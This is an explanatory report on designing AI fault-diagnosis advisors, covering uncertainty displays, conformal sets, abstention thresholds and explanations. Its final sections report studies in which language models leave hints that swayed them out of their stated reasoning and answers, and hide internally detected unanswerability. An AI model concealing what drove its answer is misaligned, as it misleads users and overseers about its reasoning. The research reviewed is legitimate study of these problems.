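|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more often. Showing uncertainty in a diagram of relations reduced outside checking. With the diagram, people clicked a link in 31.8% of cases, compared with 55.7% without any uncertainty display, and searched the web in 24.7% of cases, compared with 34.2%. None of the displays significantly changed how often people were right.

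The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of detail, because each display looked different and the word scores came from a different calculation. A word's score reflects how likely the model was to choose that word, so "worn" may score low because "damaged" was also likely, even if the model assigns a high probability to a pump fault. People may also have taken the unmarked words as confirmed. The drop in outside checking is the more worrying result for repair work, where an outside check is often the only way to expose a wrong diagnosis. Answering medical questions on a screen is only an analogy for repair, though, and a flow test is much more decisive than a web search.

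Pointing to a specific doubt and suggesting a check seems to work better than a plain label. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 people to find errors in long AI-written texts, with only five checks each. One system gave each sentence a low, medium or high label. The other listed specific doubts in order of priority, explained each one and suggested how to check it. With the second system, people finished in 22 minutes rather than 29, and wasted an average of 0.13 checks on correct statements rather than 1.75.

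Participants judged correctly 72.5% of the time with the specific doubts and 62.5% of the time with the labels, a difference that could be due to chance. Some also worried that they would miss errors in the parts the system hadn't marked. An advisor that suggests checking the pump could likewise draw attention away from the fan.

### Phrases, percentages, lists and guaranteed sets

Applied to the overheating machine, the main ways to express uncertainty look like this:

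| Format | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | "It may be the filter." | People attach different probabilities to "may" |
| Percentages | "Filter 48%, pump 32%, sensor 3%, something else 16%." | The figures can look more exact than the evidence allows |
| Ranked list | "1. Filter. 2. Pump. 3. Sensor." | The list hides the large gap between pump and sensor, and any missing cause |
| Guaranteed set | "Filter, pump or something else." | The set can be too large to help |

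A phrase such as "very likely" is quick to read and easy to understand, but the technician can't tell from it whether the advisor's confidence is above or below a 95% threshold. A percentage gives the technician that information if it is calibrated.

Ranked lists suit a technician who will work through the candidates in order, but they may omit the true cause. The heavy-vehicle system gave its three best hypotheses for each of 12 past incidents. Of two experts who knew the actual fixes, one accepted at least one hypothesis in nine incidents and the other in only four. When experts disagree this much about what counts as a correct explanation, it is also hard to say what 80% confidence in an explanation should mean.

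*Conformal prediction* produces a set of causes that contains the true one at a stated rate, such as 90%. The advisor's maker needs a collection of past cases with known faults that the model wasn't trained on. With 99 such cases, the maker notes the probability that the model gave to the true fault in each and sorts these from highest to lowest. For a 90% guarantee, the cut-off is the 90th value. If that value is 10%, then for each new case the advisor lists every cause to which the model gives a probability of at least 10%. The set will contain the true cause at least 90% of the time on average, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as the new cases come from the same mix as the old ones.

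For the overheating machine, this gives the filter, the pump and "something else". The guarantee holds, but it rules out only the sensor, and "something else" doesn't identify a part to order.

Large sets are a problem on industrial questions. *FailureSensorIQ* (Constantinides, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on which sensors would reveal which faults in pumps, motors, turbines and other machines, with two to five options per question. Even for the most accurate model tested with sets, a set built to contain the right option 90% of the time had about three options. These were older models, and better ones should produce smaller sets. If sets grow on hard cases, the technician can at least tell from a set's size that a case is hard.

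### Where the guarantee fails

The 90% is an average over all cases, so it can hide a complete failure on rare faults. Suppose 95 of every 100 machines have common faults and five have rare ones. If the set contains the true cause for 90 of the common faults and none of the rare ones, it still meets the 90% guarantee. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that the guarantee doesn't hold for each class separately, and that it can fail even if the only change is how common each class is.

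The guarantee doesn't hold for new kinds of fault. If a manufacturer changes the pump's seal and the new seal fails in a way that no past case recorded, a set of known faults can't contain the true cause. The set could include "something else" as an option, but the model has no examples from which to learn how likely that is. The set will also contain the true cause less often than promised if known faults that are hard to diagnose become more common, as *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains.

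The clearest example of how far the rate can fall comes from medicine, again as an analogy. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) took models that predict kidney disease and tested them on a different group of patients from the one used to set the guarantee. The target was 90%, but the sets contained the right answer only 22% to 25% of the time. Two of the models gave a single answer for nearly every patient, so their sets looked decisive but were mostly wrong. Good results beforehand don't rule out such a fall. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), the rates were close to the target on familiar data but ranged from 12% to 100% after conditions changed.

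The maker can watch for this weakness by recording, whenever a repair confirms the true fault, whether the set contained it. If the share of sets that do falls from 90% to 60% after a new model of pump goes on sale, the old cases no longer represent the machines in the field. By then, though, some technicians will already have acted on sets that left out the true fault.

### A number or an action

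Someone under pressure to restart a stopped production line may not read probabilities. If so, calibrating and displaying them is wasted effort, and the advisor should instead express its uncertainty as a recommended action, such as "Check the flow before ordering a pump."

Senja and colleagues' interviews with six software engineers partly support this. The assistant in the study attached a confidence label to each diagnosis. Two engineers found the label useful, while three ignored it under stress or thought it harmful. One feared that showing high confidence too early would "guide the team into the wrong direction". Several suggested capping the label at what the evidence supports and allowing gaps in the evidence to lower it.

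The engineers had good reason to be wary of that label, because it depended on how many of the assistant's data requests succeeded and how many other sources it found, not on whether the diagnosis was right. Under the published rule, the diagnosis for one of the ten staged faults earned the highest label, "Very High", although the judges rated it only partly correct and the recommended fixes unusable. In three other cases, the label was lower because some data requests failed, but the diagnosis was fully correct. The engineers' experience is therefore stronger evidence about a misleading label than about numbers in general.

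The cost calculation is a better argument for stating an action. The technician should run the flow test whether the figure is 32%, 60% or 80%, so an instruction to check the flow is enough, and it takes two seconds to read.

The same six engineers trusted the assistant's diagnoses but all questioned its recommended fixes. One said they would have trusted the assistant fully if it hadn't recommended fixes. In the icing experiments with pilots, too, wrong advice did more harm when it included an instruction. Suggesting a test is safer than suggesting a repair, because the test can show that the advisor was wrong. A test can still be dangerous if it means opening a live cabinet.

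A recommended action doesn't show the assumptions behind it. For example, an advisor might recommend a flow test because it assumes the test costs 100 euros, while the technician knows that the test will stop the line for half a day. The technician can reconsider whether the test is worthwhile if the advisor shows the probability that the pump is worn, but can only obey or refuse if the advisor just gives an instruction.

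The best compromise is probably to state the action first, then the doubt that explains it: "Check the flow before ordering a pump. There is about a one-in-three chance that the pump is worn, and a one-in-six chance that the cause is something not listed here." A busy technician can stop after the first sentence. Nobody seems to have compared such a message with percentages or lists in a real workshop, so this recommendation rests on the cost calculation and on studies of other tasks.

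The advisor should store its probabilities with each recommendation, even if technicians never look at them. Once repairs have confirmed the true faults, the maker can check whether pumps the advisor rated 97% likely to be worn were worn 97% of the time. Without that check, nobody can tell whether the advisor is right to skip the flow test.

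## When an advisor should decline to answer

An advisor that can estimate how likely its diagnosis is to be right can decide whether to give it or withhold it (*abstention*). Abstention can frustrate a technician whose machine has stopped, but it lets them start looking for the fault right away instead of possibly losing an afternoon to a wrong diagnosis.

### Four ways to withhold a diagnosis

An advisor that abstains can do more than admit that it doesn't know.

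| Response | Example for the overheating machine | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Declining | "I can't tell what is causing this." | The advisor knows nothing that would shorten the search |
| Asking for an observation | "What is the coolant pressure after the filter?" | The technician can safely get a reading that would change the ranking |
| Referring the case | "The pump maker's service desk should see these readings." | Somebody else knows more about this kind of fault |
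| Partial answer | "It isn't electrical. Beyond that I can't say." | The advisor can rule out part of the machine |

An advisor that declines to name a fault can still give a partial answer, such as ruling out an electrical fault. Like a good half-split test, this removes a large part of the machine from the search. But if the fault is electrical, the answer will send the technician to the wrong place, so the advisor needs good evidence before it rules anything out. Referring the technician to a specialist saves time only if the specialist is available and receives the readings the technician has already taken.

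### The threshold for answering

Suppose a right diagnosis leads straight to the fault, and a technician without advice needs one hour to find it. A wrong diagnosis costs four hours: three on the wrong part, then the same hour of unaided search. If the diagnosis has a probability *p* of being right, giving it costs 4(1 − *p*) hours on average and withholding it costs one hour. The advisor should therefore answer only if

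4(1 − *p*) < 1, which means *p* > 75%.

At 60% confidence, answering would cost 1.6 hours on average, although the diagnosis would be right more often than not.

In general, if declining causes a loss *d* and a wrong answer causes a loss *w*, the advisor should decline when its probability of being right is below the threshold 1 − *d*/*w*. This is *Chow's rule*, named after C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed classifiers that may reject a case instead of sorting it. The threshold has the same form as the one for running a flow test before buying a pump.

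The rule changes if the technician checks the diagnosis first. Suppose a check takes 15 minutes, never rejects a right diagnosis, and catches a share *h* of the wrong ones. After catching one, the technician still needs the hour of unaided search. Answering is now worthwhile if

0.25 + (1 − *p*)(*h* × 1 + (1 − *h*) × 4) < 1.

| Wrong diagnoses that the check catches | Answer only above |
|---|---|
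| No check | 75% |
| 26% | 77% |
| Half | 70% |
| All | 25% |

The 26% is the share of students who caught the false diagnosis in Bahner and colleagues' AutoCAMS study. A check that poor wastes more time than it saves, so the threshold rises. A check as decisive as the flow test lets the advisor offer even diagnoses that are probably wrong. With a check that catches half the errors, the advisor should decline when its confidence is below 70% and ask for a check when it is between 70% and 83%. Above 83%, the check is not worth the 15 minutes it takes.

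No single confidence threshold suits every diagnosis. Fitting a new filter takes perhaps ten minutes, so wrongly blaming the filter leads to 70 minutes of work, including the unaided search, and the threshold for naming it is only 14%. At 48% confidence, the advisor should name the filter but decline to send anyone into the gearbox. A useful partial answer raises the threshold. If "it isn't electrical" is certain and halves the unaided search, the advisor should name a cause that could take up four hours if wrong only when its confidence is above 87.5%.

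### Answering fewer cases more accurately

*Selective prediction* means applying such a threshold to a stream of cases. It trades *coverage*, the share of cases the advisor answers, for accuracy on those cases.

This example uses the earlier advisor, which was right about 54 of the 60 machines it diagnosed with 90% confidence and 16 of the 40 it diagnosed with 40% confidence. The costs are the same as in the first example, without a check.

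| Policy | Coverage | Accuracy when answering | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every case | 100% | 70% | 120 |
| Answer only the 60 confident cases | 60% | 90% | 64 |
| Decline every case | 0% | | 100 |

The other advisor in that comparison, which gave 70% confidence for every machine, could do no better than decline all 100 cases.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) gives a real example from wildlife research, in which a program sorted photographs from automatic cameras by whether they showed animals. It passed about 1% of some 150,000 test images to a person. It was right on 97.8% of the images it kept, but would have been right on only 57.7% of the rest. People on a project with 109,000 images a month would have had to look at roughly 1,000 of them.

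### Wrong advice compared with no advice

Calculations like these assume that people work as well after the advisor declines as they would have without an advisor. That may not be true of people who have come to depend on the advisor.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared wrong advice with no advice in a process-control simulation. One group diagnosed faults without an aid. Two other groups had an aid that was right on several trials in a row, then unexpectedly gave one group wrong advice and the other no advice. This was the aid's first failure for both groups, so neither had more reason than the other to expect it. Earlier comparisons had not controlled for this expectation.

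When the aid was right, people diagnosed faults faster and more accurately, and with a lower workload. Speed, accuracy and workload all got worse when the advice was wrong or disappeared, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did.

The experiment supports declining over giving a wrong answer. But an unsure advisor's answer could be right or wrong, so the experiment can't replace the calculation above. It provides evidence for one of the calculation's assumptions, that a wrong diagnosis is worse than no diagnosis.

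Wrong advice can do great harm, at least in medicine, which is only an analogy for fault diagnosis. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

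An advisor that declines to answer should tell the user so, because a blank screen could also mean that the machine is healthy or that the network is down. Among AutoCAMS students who had never seen the aid miss a fault, most overlooked the first fault it failed to announce.

It is less clear whether an advisor that declines to answer should still show its best guess. Bondi and colleagues tested this with 198 people, who each judged 80 difficult photographs that the program had deferred to humans. The program's guesses were right for half of these. For each photograph, people saw the program's guess, a note that it had deferred to them, both, or neither.

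People were right 61.9% of the time when they saw only a note that the program had deferred, compared with 58.4% when they saw neither the note nor the program's guess. Showing the guess reduced overall accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. When the guess appeared without the note, a right guess raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. Bondi and colleagues explain this by the overlap between human and machine errors. Most people already agreed with the program on the images it got right, so seeing its guess could change few answers. Wrong guesses could mislead more people because they tended to fall on images that people also found hard.

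They think that knowing the program had deferred may have made people concentrate harder. The effects are small, though, and they warn that the results probably won't hold for every task or level of expertise. A technician can also test a guess, which nobody could do with a photograph. For a fault that takes two minutes to check, I still expect an uncertain guess to be worth showing as something to test.

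### Why language models guess

Language models answer when they should decline partly because of how their makers train and test them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, distinguishes two causes.

The first arises while a model learns to predict text. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Under simplified assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no errors. By the same reasoning, a model should be more likely to misstate a torque setting that appears in a single service bulletin than the workings of a centrifugal pump, which thousands of texts describe.

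Later training could teach the model to admit such gaps, but most tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model that is 20% sure of an answer earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Developers choose between models partly by these scores, so they tend to select ones that guess.

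The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. With a penalty of 3 points, the same guess would earn 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points on average, and answering would raise the expected score only when confidence is above 75%. The repair example has the same threshold because a right diagnosis saves one hour and a wrong one wastes three.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of four leading models from late 2025 that were told the penalty for a wrong answer. The models abstained more when the penalty was higher, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored worse than they would have by never answering. Having each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed reduced errors in all four. It also lowered their scores on the ordinary test, which gives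 developers a reason not to use it.

A company can create the same incentive in its own workshop by judging an advisor on the share of service tickets that end with an AI-generated resolution, because an honest "I can't tell" then counts as a failure.

### How well language models abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test, covering 20 models and more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer. Some questions rested on a false premise, and others left out necessary information, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give it. A caveat or partial answer counted as abstention, so the scores don't show whether a model declined to answer, added a caveat or answered in part.

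Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. They often made up the missing information. Sometimes their reasoning included doubts, but they still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but do not tell the user.

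The models did particularly badly when questions lacked necessary information, which matters because technicians' first messages often leave things out. Instructions describing when to abstain helped, and they did not make the models much more likely to decline answerable questions.

The models in that test are now old, but newer ones also struggle. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models as agents on 263 pairs of tasks that measured both acting and abstaining. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models were 21 percentage points better at acting when they should than at abstaining when they should. They were no more careful when a task would change something than when it only asked for information. An advisor that behaved this way would take no more care when recommending a pump replacement than when stating the normal pressure.

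In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models answered 471 questions that lacked necessary context, and only 5.7% of those answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption. In other cases, the models asked for clarification instead of answering.

Writing the 75% threshold into the advisor's instructions may not fix this, because a model may abstain when offered the option, almost regardless of the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested twelve versions of small open models on factual questions under a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a one-line instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point.

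Larger models may follow a threshold better, as the four leading models did to some extent. It is safer to have ordinary software compare the advisor's confidence with the threshold and withhold the diagnosis if the confidence is too low. Coverage then can't rise as the threshold rises. But the confidence has to be calibrated for the cases at hand. When Moon adjusted the models' confidence using one set of questions and applied the same adjustment to another set, this method did worse at 75% than the single added line.

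### Asking before answering

Asking for an observation seems to be the best way for an advisor to decline to answer, because the observation can turn an uncertain diagnosis into a good one. But asking may also make people less critical of the answer that follows.

In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Each person received three prepared recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. One, for example, proposed installing the lock in two weeks when the deadline was one week. For half the people, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and fitted the recommendation to their answers.

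| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also accepted 60% of faulty recommendations unchanged when the fault was in a part of the plan the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They may have considered the installation settled because they had already discussed it.

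The task involved no diagnosis, and the questions concerned preferences rather than measurements. Still, the figures show how much the advice would have to improve. If people accept 52% of wrong answers instead of 39%, asking questions must reduce the number of wrong answers by a quarter to keep the number people accept from rising.

Marozzo and Liò's results suggest that this is possible but not guaranteed. As a rough comparison, if the points missing from their scores are treated as errors, five questions reduced errors by 15% and the more elaborate system reduced them by 36%. People also accepted more correct recommendations after questions, which is a further benefit.

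An advisor should therefore ask a question when the answer could change its diagnosis, and then show how it used the answer. It might say, "I have assumed that 'pump OK' means you measured the flow. If you only heard it running, measure it before opening the gearbox." This directs attention back to what the advisor asked about, where people in the experiment were most likely to miss a fault. The remedy is plausible, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test it.

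### When a weak hint beats silence

A strict confidence threshold can hide a dangerous possibility. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the machine is hot because a hose is about to burst. Inspecting the hose takes ten minutes and would reveal the damage, while a burst would stop production for 20 hours and could scald somebody. Five per cent of 20 hours is one hour, so the inspection is worthwhile on lost production alone, as it would be at any probability above about 0.8%.

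Chow's rule still holds here, but it has to be applied separately to each statement the advisor might make. If there is a 5% chance that the hose is failing, the advisor should decline to name it as the cause but can still warn the operator to check the hose before restarting, because an unnecessary check takes only ten minutes.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding an AI system's unreliable predictions partly protected clinicians from its errors. But clinicians who were told that the system had abstained missed significantly more cases that needed attention. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that nothing was seriously wrong. An advisor that declines to answer should therefore state which dangerous causes nobody has ruled out.

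If the advisor warned at every 1% chance of a fault, about 99 of every 100 warnings would be false. Besides losing the ten minutes, technicians would soon stop checking hoses. Low-probability warnings are best kept for faults that could injure someone or wreck the machine.

### An advisor too cautious to consult

Chow's rule assumes that the technician has already asked. But describing a fault takes time, and people who rarely get an answer may stop asking. More generally, people ignore or turn off automation they trust too little, according to a presentation published by the National Academies.

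Suppose it takes five minutes to type a description of a fault for the advisor. An advisor that answers 60% of cases with 90% accuracy saves an average of 22 minutes of searching per case, or 17 after subtracting the typing. One that answers only 9% of cases, the rate at which Moon's models answered when "I abstain" was an option, saves just over five minutes of searching even if it is right 99% of the time, so the technician gains almost nothing after subtracting the typing.

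An advisor that guesses more often to keep people interested loses their trust when it is wrong, and trust was slow to recover in the Berlin experiments. A cautious advisor can do better by offering something useful whenever it declines, such as a partial answer or the next test to run. It can also list the machines and kinds of fault it covers, so that people don't spend time describing a problem it can't diagnose.

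### A new fault that looks familiar

Abstention fails most seriously when the advisor cannot detect that it should abstain. Suppose the redesigned pump seal from the earlier example fails in a way that produces the same readings as a clogged filter. The advisor is still 95% confident that the filter is clogged. If a third of the machines with these readings now have the seal fault, it will be right only 63% of the time. Where a wrong diagnosis wastes four hours, it should decline to answer, but it will answer because its confidence is far above the threshold.

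Raising the threshold to 90% wouldn't help. Asking the model twice probably wouldn't either, since it would misread the evidence the same way both times.

Makers can test for this weakness by asking the advisor about fault codes and parts that don't exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that language models' responses to invented concepts reliably predict their responses to rare real ones. An advisor that confidently explains a made-up fault code is therefore unlikely to be careful with a rare genuine one. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a made-up code is unfamiliar, whereas the failed seal produces readings the advisor has seen hundreds of times.

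The signs of a new fault therefore have to come from something other than the advisor's confidence. The serial number may show that the pump has the new seal, for which there are no past cases, and software can withhold the diagnosis for that reason alone. A failed repair is another sign. If the machine still overheats with a clean filter, the advisor should withdraw its first diagnosis and ask what has changed on the machine since the old cases were recorded.

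## Which reasons an advisor should show

In several experiments, an advisor's reasons for its diagnosis made people more willing to accept it, whether the diagnosis was good or bad. Makers hope that reasons will instead help technicians tell good diagnoses from bad ones. Whether reasons help seems to depend on what they let the technician check.

### Four things called an explanation

Suppose the advisor attributes the overheating to a clogged filter. It could then offer four kinds of information, all of which people call "explanations". It could show the *evidence used*, meaning the readings and reports behind the diagnosis, or a *source*, such as a manual page or a past case. It could also give a *causal account*, which links the fault to the symptoms, or show its *reasoning record*, the text that many language models write while they work out an answer.

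| Explanation | Example | What the technician can check | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence used | "Casing at 96 degrees. Flow not measured." | Whether the readings are right and whether any are missing | A minute or two at the machine |
| Source | "Service manual, page 212." | Whether the page supports the claim and covers this machine | Seconds if the advisor quotes the sentence, minutes if the technician has to find it |
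| Causal account | "Dirt in the filter slows the coolant, so heat builds up." | Whether the fault would produce all the symptoms, including some that nobody has looked for | Knowledge of the machine, and often another reading |
| Reasoning record | "The sensor may be faulty, but the thermometer agrees with it, so..." | Whether the text contradicts itself or overlooks a reading | Several minutes of reading |

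A technician can check the evidence, the source and the causal account against something outside the advisor, but can't tell whether the reasoning record is accurate, because it describes the advisor itself.

People easily mistake an advisor's account of causes for a record of how it reached its answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine took at least some of its answers as roughly accurate descriptions of how it had reached them.

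### An argument with four premises

The usual argument for showing reasons goes like this:

1. The advisor shows the reasons for its diagnosis.
2. The technician reads them.
3. Reasons for a wrong diagnosis look worse than reasons for a right one.
4. A technician who notices bad reasons rejects the diagnosis.

If all four premises hold, people who see reasons should reject more wrong advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people recruited online. The tasks were to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so blindly following it was not the best policy. Some people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted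 phrases in a review or a short written argument for a logic question.

People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant benefit over the confidence figure. On beer reviews, for example, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence figure and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the AI's answer. For the beer reviews and logic questions, such explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there unaided.

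At least one premise must therefore have failed on the beer reviews and logic questions.

### What people do with reasons

Kim and colleagues' main experiment helps show which premises don't hold for language models. They gave 308 people eight difficult questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

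| | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Rated the justification when Theta was right (1 to 7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| Rated the justification when Theta was wrong (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |

(People agreed with so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

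The second premise is doubtful when people have to click to see a reason. Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but ignored them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

The third premise had the least support. Without sources, people rated explanations of right and wrong answers almost the same (5.52 and 5.51). The researchers had produced both kinds by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was.

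Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at 213 million out of 430 million, about half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. This gives the fourth premise some support, since some people reject advice when its reasons are visibly bad. But people still agreed with most of these answers, either because they missed the contradiction or didn't mind it.

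Sources helped more than explanations because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. But Theta's sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and an advisor's sources may not be.

A more persuasive advisor can help people if it is accurate enough, because they accept more of its right advice. If people treated a more accurate assistant as they treated Theta, adding an explanation to the sources would improve their answers once the assistant was right more than about 57% of the time. With an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would score 74% with both and 69% with sources alone. But they would score 90% by agreeing with everything it said, so the explanation would help only by making them agree more often.

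### When checking takes less effort than solving

People may skip the reasons because checking them is too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. In some conditions the AI also highlighted its route, which went through a wall when its answer was wrong.

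The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. This fits the idea that people weigh effort, because someone can solve a small maze almost as fast as they can check a route. Writing out the same route as "left, up, right" didn't help, since following it took too much work. When the highlighting changed colour where the route crossed a wall, the 15 people who saw it accepted none of the wrong answers. People also followed fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

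A maze is an unusually favourable case, because the route contains everything a person needs to check the answer. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only as far as they let people verify the answer. They compiled 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five, and in all of these, people with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the others, people with the AI didn't beat both. In the remaining three, they did so even without an explanation. These results fit the argument well, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, so their table illustrates the argument better than it tests it.

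The best evidence from technical work comes from a Siemens electronics factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had workers on one shift inspect 200 product images each for missing, wrong or faulty components. All the workers saw a picture of a faultless product and the AI's quality score. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marked where the AI had found a possible defect. The researchers ran a similar experiment with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions, but radiology is only an analogy for technical work.

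| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong predictions | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on sound and defective items. The factory workers took about five seconds per image with or without the heatmap.

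Heatmaps raised accuracy in both groups, but only the factory workers overruled more of the AI's mistakes. A likely reason is that the workers could compare the marked spot with the same spot on the faultless product and see whether a component was missing. The radiologists had no picture of the same patient's lungs without a lesion. The AI's answers were also easier to check in the factory task than in most diagnosis, because the defect was visible in the image. A diagnostic advisor could show a photograph of a clean connector to help someone check for corrosion, but a comparison photograph wouldn't help them check for a fault inside a closed pump.

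### Explained diagnoses for plant operators

Recent research on explanations for plant operators has mostly tested the explanations without testing how operators respond to them. In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026), a detector classified each of 260 incidents as coming from the process, an instrument or the path that carried the data. Language models then explained the classifications under strict rules, such as using only numbers found in the supplied facts. Of the 1,300 explanations, 1,296 followed the rules.

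The detector was wrong about 26 incidents, and every accepted explanation of those incidents gave the wrong cause because the rules required the language model to explain the detector's decision, not correct it. An operator would therefore have received a wrong diagnosis in an explanation that followed the rules. Many explanations also offered little to check. The two smaller models quoted a measurement in about 15% of cases and mostly restated what the cause meant, while the best model quoted a measurement in 65% of cases.

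Whether such text misleads operators is still unknown. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) examines fluent but wrong accounts of events in an energy grid. The paper acknowledges its assumption that these accounts mislead people, and suggests that even a study with about ten participants would show whether this is true.

### Whether written reasoning shows where an answer came from

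The first premise, that an advisor shows its reasons, assumes that these reasons actually produced the diagnosis. Researchers call such reasons *faithful*. To test for faithfulness, researchers often add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint influenced it, and a complete account of its reasoning would mention the hint.

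According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 openly available models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

Most users see only the final answer, which may reveal less than the reasoning record. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong answer that a hint suggested. The hint appeared in the reasoning record but not in the answer in 55.4% of them, and in neither in another 11.8%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest rate in *Lie to Me*, yet in 92.5% of its cases the hint appeared only in the reasoning record. These figures are rough because Young searched for keywords, which can miss paraphrases.

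A technician who types "I think the pump's gone" also gives the advisor a hint. If the advisor agrees, its answer may describe how worn pumps cause overheating without mentioning that the technician's suspicion prompted the diagnosis.

Researchers disagree about how much these tests prove. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts written steps as an explanation only if they influence the conclusion. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning unfaithful. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, treats the written reasoning as a scratchpad that helps a model with long tasks, and thinks it can be informative without being a full account (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes the more practical standard of whether an explanation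 helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, and argues that models' explanations do.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that only 19.2% of the symptoms that models cited when answering medical questions had influenced their answers. Medical questions are only an analogy for fault diagnosis, but this result gives some grounds for caution about the reasons a model cites.

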